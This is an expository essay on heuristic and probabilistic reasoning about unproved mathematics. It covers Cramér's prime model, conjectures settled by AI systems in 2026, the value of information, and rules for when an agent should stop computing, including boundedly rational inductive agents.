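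The presumption of independence correctly predicts that M(n) sometimes falls outside Mertens's limits, but it is badly wrong about when this first happens. About 61 per cent of numbers receive a score. If the scores were independent coin tosses, M(n) would typically be about 0.78 × √n in size and would be outside the limits roughly a fifth of the time. There would then be a great many exceptions below 10^16, but there are none, because the scores are connected in a way that keeps M(n) much smaller than a sum of coin tosses.

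Another regularity misled people for similar reasons. In every case anyone has computed, the sum of 1/ln x for all x up to n is slightly more than the number of primes up to n. At n = 10^9, the excess is about 1,700. But Littlewood proved in 1914 that the difference changes sign infinitely often.

Harald Cramér's model from the 1930s applies the presumption of independence to the primes as a whole. It replaces them with a random set that includes each number x with probability 1/ln x, independently of all others, and treats whatever is almost certain for the random set as likely for the primes. The model has the same error for twin primes as the first estimate above. Counting the primes in an interval doesn't involve pairs, so one might hope that the model at least gets that number right.

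Near 10^100, ln x is about 230. An interval of length (ln x)³, or 12.2 million, should contain about 53,000 primes, with random variation of around 230, or 0.4 per cent. This percentage shrinks as x grows, and in Cramér's model intervals of this kind eventually all contain almost exactly the expected number. In 1985 Helmut Maier proved that this is false for the real primes, because infinitely many such intervals contain at least some fixed percentage more primes than expected, and infinitely many others contain at least some fixed percentage fewer.

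The cause is again divisibility by small primes. Removing all multiples of 2, 3, 5 and 7 leaves every prime larger than 7, and the same holds for longer lists of small primes. The remaining numbers are not spread quite evenly, and Maier found intervals that consistently have too many or too few of them. Andrew Granville later argued that the same effect makes the largest gaps between primes at least 12 per cent longer than Cramér had supposed.

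Mathematicians still use Cramér's model for questions they call "global", such as the number of primes up to n. Christiano and colleagues point out that nobody has defined "global", so whether the model applies is a matter of judgement. Letting people add any true property of the primes to the model would not fix it, because a careful choice of properties would then support almost any conclusion.

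### The conjectures settled in 2026

The Riemann hypothesis is a global question of this sort. In its simplest form, it says that the number of primes up to n differs from the prediction of Cramér's model by no more than about √n, the usual size of a random error. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof found with the company's AI system Claude. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, notes that the proof also covers a more general version. It has about 17 million lines in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reported that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several checking programs.

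The truth of the Riemann Hypothesis surprised people much less than its proof did. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes Riemann calling it very probable in 1859. According to *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026), almost nobody thought it was false, and computers had confirmed the first 12 trillion cases. Mathematicians had learned from Mertens's conjecture not to rely on such checks alone, but they also had the random model and André Weil's proof, in the 1940s, of a close counterpart for curves. Littlewood, however, wrote in 1962 that he believed the hypothesis was false.

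A month before the full proof, AI proved a weaker version that limits the error to about n^(7/8). By Pólya's rule, this could hardly have changed an expert's opinion, because the weaker version follows from the hypothesis. Anyone who was nearly sure of the hypothesis was already at least as sure of the weaker version.

Three other well-known conjectures in computer science and geometry were less alike in how much confidence they had attracted.

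| Conjecture | Opinion beforehand | Main grounds | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VP ≠ VNP | Nearly everyone expected it to be true | No fast way to compute the permanent after decades of trying | Proved, November 2026 |
| Unique Games | Divided | A fairly fast algorithm (2010) counted against it, and a proof of a related statement (2018) for it | Proved, October 2026 |
| Polynomial Hirsch | No firm consensus | Known examples exceeded an older, stricter limit by only about 5 per cent, but the best proved limit was far higher | Disproved, November 2026 |

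The Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, implies that for many optimisation problems even slightly improving on the standard approximate methods is NP-hard. According to the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, a fairly short path of edges connects any two corners of a many-sided solid, even in high dimensions. Opinion on both was divided, so their outcomes are little evidence of how well experts judge.

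Cases where nearly everyone was wrong are more informative. Pagel lists two conjectures that mathematicians had widely believed and AI systems disproved in 2026. One was Paul Erdős's 80-year-old conjecture about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The other was the Jacobian conjecture in algebra. Pagel also lists OpenAI's disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a common assumption about how slow any method for solving SAT must be.

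Much of the confidence in Erdős's conjecture came from the failure to find a better arrangement of points. Pólya's rule shows how weak such evidence can be. Suppose someone starts with a credence of 0.5 in the conjecture and thinks that decades of searching would have had a 70 per cent chance of missing a better arrangement if one existed. After those searches fail, their credence should be 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7), or 59 per cent. A much higher figure would be reasonable only if people were likely to have found a better arrangement had there been one. Failed searches still have some value as evidence, since the case for VP ≠ VNP also relied heavily on them and VP ≠ VNP turned out to be true.

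These results don't measure how often expert opinion is right, because a conjecture enters the record only when someone settles it, and some kinds are easier to settle than others. A single counterexample can refute a general claim, while a proof has to cover every case. If 90 of 100 widely believed conjectures are true, and researchers settle a tenth of the true ones and half of the false ones, they will have proved 9 and refuted 5. More than a third of the settled conjectures will be false, compared with a tenth of the whole list.

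The bias can also run the other way. Mathematicians prefer subjects with enough structure to make proofs possible, and structure also makes it easier to guess correctly. Christiano and colleagues suspect that many true statements have no proof. Their example is a complicated function that outputs 0 or 1 with no visible pattern, and the claim that, for every N above 100, more than 1 per cent of its first N outputs are 1s. The claim is almost certainly true for most such functions, but proving it would require some structure in the function. If they are right, many such claims will never be proved, so they will never count in favour of heuristic reasoning even if they are true.

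A fairer test would start from a fixed list of open questions and record the estimates before anyone knew the answers. Christiano and colleagues took a first step by sampling from Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory. They judged that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than three quarters of the conjectures, but warned that bias might have affected their count. That figure shows how often such arguments are available. To find out how often they are right, someone would have to return to the list after many more of its problems have been settled, and allow for those still open.

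## When to stop deducing and act

Someone who has to act on an unproved statement can rely on their present credence or first spend longer on the deduction. In 1967, L. J. Savage wanted a theory of rational choice that accounted for the time and effort deduction takes. The same year, I. J. Good published a short proof that when information is free, getting it never lowers the expected utility of a decision, which is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by the person's credences. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces earlier versions of the idea to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 article by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and Savage's own 1954 book.

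### Why free information never hurts

Suppose a person must choose among several options and can first make a free observation. Let A be the option with the highest expected utility on their present credences. After any finding, they will choose whichever option is then best, and its expected utility given that finding is at least as high as A's. The expected utility of observing first is the average of the chosen options' expected utilities over all the findings, weighted by the probability of each finding. The same average for A is the expected utility of choosing now. Observing first is therefore at least as good as choosing now, and it is strictly better unless A would remain a best choice whatever the finding.

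Suppose a ticket costs 4 dollars and pays 10 if a remote digit of π is a 7. For someone whose credence in that is 1/10, buying the ticket has an expected value of −3 dollars, so it is better to decline and get 0. Someone who calculates the digit first will buy the ticket only if it wins, which gives a one-in-ten chance of gaining 6 dollars, or 60 cents on average. The calculation is worth doing if it costs less than 60 cents, but it would be worth nothing to a logically omniscient person, who would already know the digit.

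Pettigrew uses the theorem to answer the charge that a theory that doesn't require logical omniscience excuses lazy thinkers. On this account, logical learning works like empirical learning, so a person can weigh the expected gain from reasoning against the time and effort it takes, and ought to reason when the gain is larger. This explains why we criticise someone who doubts that "neither A nor B" implies "not A" but are patient with a beginner who doubts a harder law. The effort also varies between people, since a derivation that takes a logic teacher a few seconds may take a student an evening.

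Pettigrew's rule also gives a reason why an agent with unlimited computing power should know every logical truth but need not know every empirical one. Reasoning would take this agent no time or effort, but it would still need instruments such as telescopes to gather evidence. Good's theorem permits the agent to learn truths that could not affect any decision, but does not require it. The duty to learn even those truths comes from a parallel theorem about accuracy, under which people should expect free information to make their credences more accurate if it might change them.

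Calculations often stop partway, leaving a person more confident but not certain. Good's proof assumes that people learn each finding with certainty. In *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (1989), Graves extended the proof to uncertain information, provided that people update by Richard Jeffrey's rule.

A weakness of the rule is that it measures the gain from calculating by the person's own credences. Someone who is 99 per cent sure, for no reason, that the digit is a 7 values the ticket at $5.90 without the calculation and $5.94 with it. Checking is worth only 4 cents to this person, compared with 60 cents to the careful person, so people with the least basis for their confidence may have the least incentive to check it.

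### The price of an inference

Ian Hacking, who introduced personal possibility, worked out a case with explicit costs. A bettor has to compare products of binary numbers and can either guess or do the multiplication. Guessing has an expected value of 80 cents. Betting after the calculation is worth $2.40 before costs, and each inference costs 25 cents. Calculating is therefore better than guessing only if it takes six inferences or fewer, since six leave 90 cents and seven leave 65 cents.

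Hacking's bettor can make this comparison only by knowing roughly how many inferences the calculation will take. Suppose instead that it is equally likely to take 2 or 20. Always finishing it would cost an average of $2.75, more than the bet is worth. But the bettor can make two inferences and, if they don't produce the answer, guess. That plan is worth half of $2.40 plus half of 80 cents, minus the 50 cents spent, or $1.10. A hard calculation can be worth starting even when it would not be worth finishing, so the bettor needs a rule for whether to begin and when to give up.

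### Belief during an unfinished proof search

Such a rule needs some measure of progress, which many theorem provers don't offer. A resolution prover, for example, keeps deriving new clauses, but the number derived is a poor guide to whether a contradiction is near. Horvitz and Klein (1995), in *Reasoning, Metareasoning, and Mathematical Truth*, chose a different method that let them measure how much of the search was complete.

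As in resolution, the program adds the negation of the conclusion to the premises and writes everything as clauses. A path consists of one alternative from each clause. It is open if it does not contain both a statement and its negation, and an open path describes a case in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. The conclusion follows exactly when there are no open paths.

With 20 clauses of three alternatives each, there are 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, paths. If the picks from the first two clauses contradict each other, the program can discard every path that starts with them, a ninth of the total, without following those paths to the end. It keeps a running count of the paths it has dealt with.

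Let p be the prior probability that the conclusion follows, and let q be the probability that the search would get this far without finding an open path if the conclusion did *not* follow. If the conclusion does follow, the search is certain to get this far. By Bayes's rule, the credence that the conclusion follows is then

p / (p + q × (1 − p)).

Horvitz and Klein estimated p and q from 750 random problems, each with 20 clauses of three alternatives built from four letters. In 30 per cent of the problems there was no open path, so p was 0.3. In a fifth of the others, the search had not yet found an open path after covering 40 per cent of the space, so q was 0.2 at that point. If a search gets that far without finding an open path, the credence that the conclusion follows rises from 0.3 to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7), or 0.68.

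They also tried a heuristic that reorders the alternatives within each clause before the search starts. The search then finds any open paths sooner, which lowers q to 0.08 at the same point and raises the credence to 0.84. A better search method makes an unsuccessful search for a counterexample stronger evidence that none exists.

A 16-row truth table would have settled any of these problems, so the experiment shows how to calculate the credences but not that the method saves time. The prior of 0.3 is also specific to formulas randomly generated in this way, so an engineer checking a circuit would need statistics from similar circuits.

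The method is harder to extend to first-order logic, because the search space can keep growing during the search and there may be no total against which to measure progress. Horvitz and Klein suggested estimating the size of the space statistically. Logical induction doesn't solve this problem because, as *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes, it gives no effective estimates of how much computation a task will need.

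### Whether to continue the search

Horvitz and Klein also gave formulas for choosing between acting now and searching further. With two possible actions, both are equally good at some threshold credence. Further search is valuable only if it might move the credence across that threshold or settle the question by finding an open path.

In an invented example, relying on the conclusion gains 10 dollars if it follows from the premises and loses 10 if it doesn't. Not relying on it gains and loses nothing, so the threshold is 1/2. Each fifth of the search costs 50 cents, paid in advance. If the conclusion doesn't follow, there are three open paths at random places, so the chance of missing all of them after searching a share s of the space is (1 − s)³. After two fifths of the search, that chance is 0.22, close to the 0.2 in the experiment.

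| Share searched without finding an open path | Credence that the conclusion follows | Value of the best action now | Gain from one more fifth, before its cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.30 | 0 (don't rely on it) | 0 |
| 1/5 | 0.46 | 0 (don't rely on it) | 2.26 |
| 2/5 | 0.66 | 3.30 (rely on it) | 2.36 |
| 3/5 | 0.87 | 7.40 (rely on it) | 1.14 |
| 4/5 | 0.98 | 9.63 (rely on it) | 0.18 |

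After four fifths of the search, the last fifth would gain 18 cents and cost 50, so the agent should act without finishing the proof. In the first row, one fifth of the search is worthless by itself, because it can raise the credence only to 0.46, still below the threshold. But an agent that plans to search up to four fifths, stopping early if it finds an open path, gains an average of $1.72 after costs. Horvitz and Klein warned that looking only one step ahead can miss gains like this.

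### Algorithms that can stop at any time

A prover that reports its credence as it runs is an anytime algorithm, a term due to Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy. People can interrupt such an algorithm whenever they need an answer, and the answer tends to improve the longer it has run. Horvitz had independently described the same idea as flexible computation. Rabin's primality test, which repeats in rounds, is another example. A program that runs through a truth table and prints "valid" or "not valid" only at the end gives no answer if stopped halfway.

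Anytime algorithms are particularly useful when several questions compete for the same time. *The control of reasoning in resource-bounded agents* (Schut and Wooldridge, 2001) compares two ways of using that time. In Boddy and Dean's approach, the agent knows how the quality of each procedure's answer depends on running time, and schedules the procedures to get the best overall result. An agent with time for 20 rounds of Rabin's test and two equally important numbers to check would normally give each number 10 rounds, because early rounds reduce the doubt much more than late ones. In Russell and Wefald's approach, the agent decides at every moment whether to deliberate further or act.

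An agent should stop deducing and act when no available computation has a positive value. *Learning to select computations* (2017) defines a computation's value as the expected improvement in the decision from performing the computation and continuing in the best way afterwards, minus a penalty for all that computing.

A computation that reduces uncertainty is still worthless if it can't change the decision. Suppose a chess program estimates its chance of winning at 0.60 with move A and 0.50 with move B. Analysing A would change the estimate for A to either 0.55 or 0.65. A would still look better than B, so that analysis has no value. Analysing B, the move that looks worse, has a one-in-four chance of raising the estimate for B to 0.70. The program would then switch to B and improve its estimated chance of winning by 0.10, so analysing B is worth 0.025 before subtracting the value of the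 time it takes.

Calculating the exact value of a computation requires considering every computation that might follow it. Russell and Wefald simplified this by treating each computation as if it were the last before acting, which they called the single-step assumption. The agent estimates the value of each possible next step on that basis, takes the best one if its value is positive, and repeats. One can simplify further by assuming that each computation affects the estimated value of only one option, as in the chess example.

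Russell and Wefald showed in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989) that the single-step assumption does not hold in general. An Othello program that used it still soundly beat a standard search program while examining significantly fewer positions. Both programs used the same formula to evaluate positions, so the advantage came from how the program chose which ones to examine.

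### The cost of deciding how long to think

An agent that accounts for the time thinking takes faces a regress. Calculating the value of further thought also takes time. To know whether that calculation was worthwhile, the agent would have to calculate its value too, and so on.

Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, treated the first level of this regress as a decision problem. An agent has to choose among options of unknown value and can learn about them by running simulations, each at a cost c. They proved that if the agent stops optimally, it runs on average no more simulations than the gain from perfect information divided by c. In Hacking's example the gain is $1.60 and each inference costs 25 cents, so the limit is an average of 6.4 inferences.

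The limit applies only to the average. Suppose one option succeeds half the time, and another succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time, with equal probability. When the agent simulates the second option, a success and a failure cancel out, so the evidence may be balanced again after any even number of simulations. If simulations are quick enough, the agent should then run another. The probability of a long run falls exponentially with its length, but an agent that always chooses correctly whether to continue can still spend more time on the decision than it was worth.

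In some cases one can work out the best stopping rule exactly. Hay and colleagues considered a choice between an option of known value and one whose success rate could be anything from 0 to 1, with every rate equally likely. If success is worth 1 and each simulation subtracts c from the payoff, the agent should never run more than 1/(4c) − 3 simulations, which is 247 when c is 0.001. Finding the best rule then means considering each of the roughly 31,000 combinations of successes and failures up to that number. If considering one combination took as much computing as one simulation, finding the rule would subtract about 31 times the value of a success.

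That effort could still be worthwhile for a rule that will guide many thousands of decisions. This is the idea behind bounded optimality, which Russell and Devika Subramanian developed in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). Good had distinguished ordinary rationality, or "type I", from a "type II" that takes account of the time and effort spent deliberating. Russell and Subramanian applied the standard to the agent's program instead of its individual decisions. A program is boundedly optimal if no other program that could run on the same machine would do better on average in its environment. Such a program can follow a fixed policy, such as "search four fifths of the space, then act", without having to justify each decision to stop.

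The agent then no longer faces the regress, but the designer still has to find the best program, which is usually very hard. A fixed policy also works only while the problems resemble those it was designed for. A person facing an unfamiliar question has neither a designer nor statistics, so bounded optimality defines success without giving them much help in achieving it.

One-step lookahead requires far less planning. Hay and colleagues proved that whenever this rule runs another computation, the best possible rule would also continue, so it can stop too early but never too late. In the table for the theorem prover, it never starts the search and gives up an average gain of $1.72. They proposed a "blinkered" rule that looks many steps ahead but assumes that all further computation will concern a single option. This holds in the example, where only the value of relying on the conclusion is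 uncertain, so the blinkered rule would start the search. Rules from this work also selected moves in Go better than a popular method that treats simulated moves as if they were real, even though exploring a bad move in a simulation does no more harm than exploring a good one.

A third possibility is to learn the rule from experience. *Learning to select computations* describes reasoning as a sequence of moves between positions, where the positions are the agent's beliefs and the moves are computations. Each move carries a penalty, and the reward comes when the agent stops and acts. A program can practise on many such problems and learn which computations tend to be worth the penalty. It could learn, for example, that the first fifth of a proof search is worth doing even though it is never useful by itself. But practice also takes computing time, and the learned rule may fail on new kinds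 of problems.

The replies differ in who does the planning and when. In each case, the agent eventually follows some rule without calculating whether it is the best one. That seems acceptable, since a rule can save more effort than it takes even if nobody has proved it optimal. For example, a minute spent finding out that a calculation would take hours can be worthwhile even if nobody calculated the value of that minute beforehand.

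### Learning which promises to trust

Logical induction concerns credences, and turning credences into choices raises further difficulties. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) therefore develops a standard that applies directly to choices. The agent in this theory faces an endless series of decisions. In each round it chooses an option, estimates the reward from it and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. It never finds out what rewards the other options would have given.

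The agent considers a list of hypotheses, which are programs that recommend an option in each round and promise a certain reward. It is a boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA, if it meets two conditions:

- Its estimates are not too high on average in the long run.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent has a reason to reject it. It must have tested the hypothesis by following its recommendations, and the total of rewards minus promises in those tests must fall without limit over the rounds in which it rejects the hypothesis.

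Suppose that in round t the agent can take either a known amount x or a payment equal to the 2^t-th binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1. One hypothesis always recommends the known amount and promises x. Since taking the known amount always yields x, the agent can reject this hypothesis only finitely often, so its estimates must eventually be at least x. Another hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If the agent can't predict the digits, it earns 0.50 on average when it tests this hypothesis. Its estimates must therefore eventually be at least 0.49, and the same argument applies to any other number below 0.50.

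Because its estimates can't be too high on average, the agent must earn about as much as the larger of x and 0.50. It can do this only by taking the digit when x is below 0.50 and the known amount when x is above 0.50, in all but a vanishing share of rounds. A sensible person would bet the same way, and doing so doesn't require calculating any digits.

To construct such an agent, Oesterheld and colleagues hold an auction in each round. Every hypothesis has some wealth and can't bid more than it has. The highest bidder determines the agent's choice and its estimate, pays its bid and receives the reward. A hypothesis that overestimates its rewards loses wealth and can no longer win. Each hypothesis also receives a small allowance every round, so an unlucky one eventually gets another chance. In one version, the i-th hypothesis receives 1/(t × i²) in round t. Each hypothesis's total allowance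 grows without limit, but after a million rounds the total paid to all hypotheses is only about 24. Overestimates can't add up to more than this, so they average less than 0.00003 per round.

The auction takes only slightly more time per round than the hypotheses are allowed. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a BRIA that considers every hypothesis within a time limit must itself take longer than that limit. Logical inductors likewise need more time than their traders.

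They also prove that if a fast program can always identify an option that pays at least a certain amount, the agent will earn at least that amount on average in the long run. The agent therefore won't keep losing money to a Dutch book when it could have refused the bets. Another result is that if an option's payments have a known average but are unpredictable to programs with the agent's computing power, the agent will earn at least that average.

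These guarantees apply even when the rewards depend on what the agent chooses. Suppose one option gives a reward of 1/2, and another gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 if it doesn't. An omniscient agent that always chose the better option would face a contradiction, because knowing that it would choose the first option would give it a reason to choose the second. A BRIA learns from its tests that choosing the second option always gives 0, so it takes the certain 1/2 in nearly every round.

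The reward can include a penalty for thinking. In the example of the theorem prover, the options in each round could include "act now" and "search up to four fifths, then act", with rewards scaled from 0 to 1 after subtracting the penalty for searching. If the second option's net rewards varied unpredictably around a fixed average, the agent would eventually earn at least that average without calculating the value of any computation. However, the whole plan has to be a single option, because a BRIA considers only the reward of the current round and would otherwise have no reason to accept the penalty for the first fifth of the search.

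All the guarantees concern the long run, which can be very long. A hypothesis that must bid 0.50 to win its first auction has to save that amount from its allowances. With the allowances above, the thousandth hypothesis on the list would need about e^500,000 rounds. If the allowances shrank in proportion to 1/√t instead, it would need about 60 billion rounds, but the agent could overestimate its rewards by more in the meantime. Oesterheld and colleagues accept this limitation. They think there can be no theory of how best to use ten hours of computing on any given problem, or of the odds at which to bet on Goldbach's conjecture.
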